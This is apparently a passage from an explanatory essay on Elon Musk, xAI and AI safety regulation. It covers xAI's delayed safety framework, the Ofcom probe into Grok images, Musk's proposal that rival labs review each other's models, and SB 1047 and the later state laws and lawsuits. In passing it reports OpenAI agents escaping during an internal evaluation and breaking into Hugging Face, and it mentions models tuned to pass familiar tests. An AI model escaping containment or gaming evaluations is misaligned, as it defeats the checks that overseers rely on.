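xAI made a more specific promise in May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul. With 15 other companies it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does if it finds them. The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, but the draft covered only future models that it was not yet developing. The company gave itself three months to finish the policy, missed its deadline of 10 May, and published the final version on 20 August.

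In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish alongside a frontier model. Fortune (2025) reported that the company claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. A system card followed in August, six weeks after the release. Other laboratories have also published such reports late. But Musk had told Sunak that insight would be powerful even without rules, and a system card is about the easiest kind of insight for a company to offer. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework, which xAI had previously kept voluntarily.

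That same month Musk came into conflict with Ofcom, the British communications and online safety regulator, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". Within days X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Ofcom welcomed the change and said it would continue its investigation.

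The case concerned illegal content on a social network, so it is little evidence of Musk's views on testing frontier models. It also does not support his faith in publicity. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, the day X limited Grok's image tool to paying users. By then, ministers and other governments were already threatening action. X introduced the stronger restriction after Ofcom had opened its case.

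### Rivals as referees

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government oversight of unreleased models. The scheme was voluntary, like the Bletchley agreement. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that OpenAI previewed the abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to officials that month, but called this a "short-term step" and did not expect it to become standard.

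In July Musk proposed that AI companies should review each other's models instead. He told The Economist that the leading companies should hold a call about safety every few weeks and give rivals a week or two of early access to each new model, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". Government would step in only if a company failed to work on a flagged security problem. He thought an official who lacked deep technical understanding and did not work at the frontier would find it hard to judge whether a model was fit for release. He wanted the scheme to begin immediately, because he considered even six months a long delay at the current pace.

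Musk gave further reasons at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September. According to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he argued that developers can't evaluate their own work because they always miss something, much as writers stop seeing the mistakes in their own books. Developers may also tune a model to pass familiar tests without making it safer, which is harder when several rivals run their own tests. If a rival used its access to copy the model, the copying should be visible in the logs. Musk compared the plan to film ratings, which American studios introduced to head off government censorship. He acknowledged that Congress might eventually need to set up a regulator. He also said that his earlier message that "Dario is right" referred to Dario Amodei's warning about the danger, rather than his particular remedies.

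Sunak had made the same point in 2023, that AI companies should not mark their own homework, and concluded that a government institute should test their models. Musk's doubts about officials have some force, but Britain set up the institute to acquire the expertise he says they lack, and by 2024 it was testing frontier models. Rival companies already have that expertise, and they have a motive to look hard for faults. There is a precedent from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for safety tests, an experiment described in OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

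But a rival also gains from delaying a competitor's launch, and companies that review each other every few weeks may learn to go easy on one another. The film industry avoids this problem by having a ratings board rate films instead of competing studios. Timing is another weakness. Musk cited the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they escaped during an internal evaluation. A rival given access a week or two before release could easily be too late to prevent something like that.

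Musk's competitors supported other plans. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators, who would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would make such evaluators compulsory, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed in July. Axios reported that Musk had publicly praised Hassabis's plan about a week before he proposed his own looser one. Musk's plan extended further abroad, as he asked in September for "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part.

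Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. He was answering Amodei, but the objection applies at least as well to Musk's plan, in which the same companies would also do the testing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but can't change what a company does unless someone makes the company fix them. Under Musk's plan, the government would have to do that, so officials whose technical judgement Musk doubts would decide the matter if a company disputed a rival's finding.

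## The endorsement of California's SB 1047 in August 2024

On 26 August 2024, two days before the State Assembly voted on California's SB 1047, Musk wrote that the state should probably pass the bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it in February. The bill set out specific powers for a referee, which Musk had not done when he called for one in Washington and Britain.

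### What the bill required

The bill's final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. If a company trained a covered model further, the result counted as a new one once the extra training exceeded 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would update the operation thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

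Before training a model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions where needed, and show the state attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general.

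Under SB 1047, critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not cover biased hiring tools, deepfakes, or harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

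The attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. They applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could ask a court for an order against any violation, so a judge could have blocked a release.

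Employees could report a violation or a dangerous model to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and the company could not stop or punish them. A recent case at OpenAI supported this clause. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher there, had given up his equity rather than sign an agreement not to talk about the company.

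The developer ran the tests and decided for itself whether the model was safe enough, so the bill did not create a licensing system. It was still much stricter than what Musk had described at Bletchley, which was an observer who could sound an alarm.

### Whether it would have bound xAI

xAI had just opened a computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, for which Musk had announced 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At about 4×10^14 useful operations per second each, that many chips perform 4×10^19 operations per second and pass 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. This takes some 69 million chip-hours. The run would therefore pass the $100 million threshold too at any price above $1.44 per chip-hour, which is less than cloud companies typically charged in 2024.

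xAI released Grok 2 that August and Grok 3 the following February, according to its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took roughly 3×10^25 operations to train, less than a third of the bill's threshold, and that Grok 3 took several times 10^26. So xAI probably had no covered model when Musk posted, but would have had one within six months. If the governor had signed the bill, it would have taken effect in January 2025, and xAI would have had to assess Grok 3 for critical harm before releasing it. xAI did not finish its own safety framework until August 2025.

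Training its models in Tennessee would not have exempted xAI from SB 1047, because the bill defines a developer as anyone who trains a covered model, regardless of where. *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) notes that xAI would have been subject to the bill despite Musk's pledge to leave the state. A company with no ties to California might have persuaded a court that the state had no authority over it, but xAI could not easily have made that argument with its headquarters in Palo Alto.

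### "A tough call"

Musk wrote that it was "a tough call and will make some people upset", but that "all things considered" California should probably pass the bill. He reasoned that governments already regulate any product or technology that poses a potential risk "to the public" (The Washington Times, 2024). He also claimed to have advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, though his earliest documented call for it was in October 2014, less than ten years earlier.

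In further posts he called the endorsement a "bitter pill" and said it was consistent with his past views. He pointed out that the xAI team was mainly in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024). He named no clause he liked or disliked and did not explain why the call was tough. The comparison with other products supports regulating AI in general, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether this bill had the right thresholds or penalties.

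### The case against the bill, and the replies

Most of the industry opposed SB 1047, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2024) reported that several prominent Democrats also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. Ro Khanna opposed it too, although he had suggested an AI regulator to Musk the year before. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, supported the bill. Anthropic had worked to lighten the bill's legal obligations and gave the amended version cautious approval, though Dario Amodei told the governor that some aspects still seemed "concerning or ambiguous to us".

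OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Wiener agreed in principle, but told Bloomberg TV that Congress had "a very poor record" on regulating technology and that he didn't expect this to change. He has been right so far. He had presented the bill as building on President Biden's executive order on AI, the nearest thing to a federal rule for large models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

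Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had written in July that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". This was an exaggeration. By Meta's own figures, its largest open model that summer took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, well under the bill's threshold, and the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. But LeCun had a point about future models. A developer had to take reasonable care that cheap modifications of its model would not cause critical harm, and a company that lets anyone download a model can't supervise how people modify it. Supporters could reply that the bill was meant for models that strangers can easily turn into weapons. That is a good reply, but it means accepting that the bill might have kept some open models off the market.

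The broadest objection was economic. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as a global hub at risk (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener had called the bill "light-touch". A written protocol, some tests and a yearly audit would cost little compared with the more than $100 million a company would be about to spend on computing power for one model. The cost of possible lawsuits was harder to estimate, because nobody knew what a court would count as reasonable care in training an AI model. Developers would also have gained little by leaving California, since their duties did not depend on where they trained their models.

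### Musk's motives

The endorsement invited suspicion because Musk was competing with the companies that the bill would regulate. The explanation with the longest supporting record is that he believed in AI regulation. He had called for it since well before he founded xAI, and the bill would have applied to his own company. Endorsing the bill also meant siding with Wiener, with whom he had clashed over a law on whether schools must tell parents about a child's gender identity, though it took Musk only a few posts.

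There is little evidence for the more cynical reading that Musk endorsed the bill to gain an advantage over rivals, beyond an incentive that is itself doubtful. He had sued OpenAI twice, OpenAI opposed the bill, and xAI was trying to catch up, so anything that slowed the leaders would have helped him. But the bill would probably have burdened xAI more than OpenAI or Google. Its thresholds were the same for everyone, and the leading laboratories already had written safety policies and teams to carry them out, whereas xAI had published neither a framework nor a draft of one.

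A third explanation is the influence of xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks. The political arm of his Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's co-sponsors, the outside groups that promote a bill in the California legislature. It later joined two allied groups in publishing *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Hendrycks had the access and the motive to ask Musk for his support, but neither man has publicly said that he did. His influence might explain why Musk spoke up for this particular bill, but not Musk's general view, which predated xAI by years.

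Musk most likely seems to have endorsed the bill mainly out of conviction, perhaps with some prompting from Hendrycks. The strength of that conviction is less certain, because he said California should "probably" pass the bill, which is weak wording from someone who had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat.

### The votes and the veto

In May the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, as recorded in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amended version the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown over the summer, even though the amendments had softened the bill.

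Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified, but he wanted one based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

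TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's reply that the veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two complaints are in tension, and the one about deployment settings is also weak for critical harms, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whether a company deploys it in a hospital or as a homework helper.

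Newsom's argument about cost was stronger. The state agency could have changed the bill's threshold for computing operations, but not its $100 million cost threshold. Because computing gets cheaper, a model as capable as one the bill covered in 2025 could have cost too little to be covered a few years later. But this was a reason to amend the bill, and the veto provided no alternative. Fortune (2024) quoted Wiener as saying that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Musk's support had evidently not been enough to prevent the veto.

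### What later state laws kept

Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop workable rules. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test, and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and may not punish whistleblowers. The law has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

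New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 but sets a stricter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers have 72 hours, as under SB 1047, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Illinois has added SB 315, which Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* groups with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a law with transparency measures. California and New York have kept most of what Musk at Bletchley called "insight" in SB 1047 but dropped most of what he called "oversight".

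Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Musk appears to have taken no public position on any of the three laws, but his company has challenged other state AI laws in court.

### xAI's lawsuits

Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the details of its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, and that it is unconstitutionally vague because it does not define "dataset" or specify how general a "high-level" summary may be.

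On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). But a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success, and he found that xAI had relied too much on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse him on 18 November. The court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

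Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, objects that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity, and that it therefore forced Grok to adopt the state's views on race. Besides this free speech claim, xAI argued that the law was vague, denied equal protection and regulated AI development that took place entirely outside Colorado. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. According to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, this was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

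No judge ruled on these arguments before the law changed. The court suspended enforcement at both sides' joint request, and on 14 May Colorado replaced the act with a new one that applies from January 2027, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) explains. In October the suit was still open and enforcement still suspended, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

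xAI filed a third suit in July 2026, against Minnesota's ban on software that makes nude images of real people. A judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

### Whether the lawsuits conflict with the endorsement

Someone can consistently support state rules to prevent mass casualties and still oppose state rules on training data or discrimination. SB 1047 also had stronger protections for trade secrets than AB 2013 has, at least by xAI's account of AB 2013. Developers could remove trade secrets from whatever they published, and the attorney general had to keep the full versions confidential, so xAI's property argument would hardly have applied to SB 1047.

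xAI's other arguments would have applied to SB 1047. The bill required developers to publish safety protocols and audit reports, which is compelled speech in the same sense as requiring a summary of training data. It also reached beyond the state's borders, which was xAI's complaint about Colorado's law. Its key terms could also be called vague, although courts have long experience with "reasonable care".

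The free speech argument matters most because it could affect the laws that came after SB 1047. xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. Transformer reports that if the judges agree and strike down AB 2013 on that basis, the disclosure rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 could be struck down too. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief against xAI, expects the courts to lean towards California. He thinks one could plausibly conclude that xAI "doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period".

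That may be too strong, since a company's lawyers usually make every argument that might win, and xAI has not sued over SB 53. But Musk controls the company and could tell it to argue only that its trade secrets need protection. Instead, two years after he endorsed SB 1047, xAI is asking for a ruling that would probably have made much of that bill's disclosure section unenforceable.
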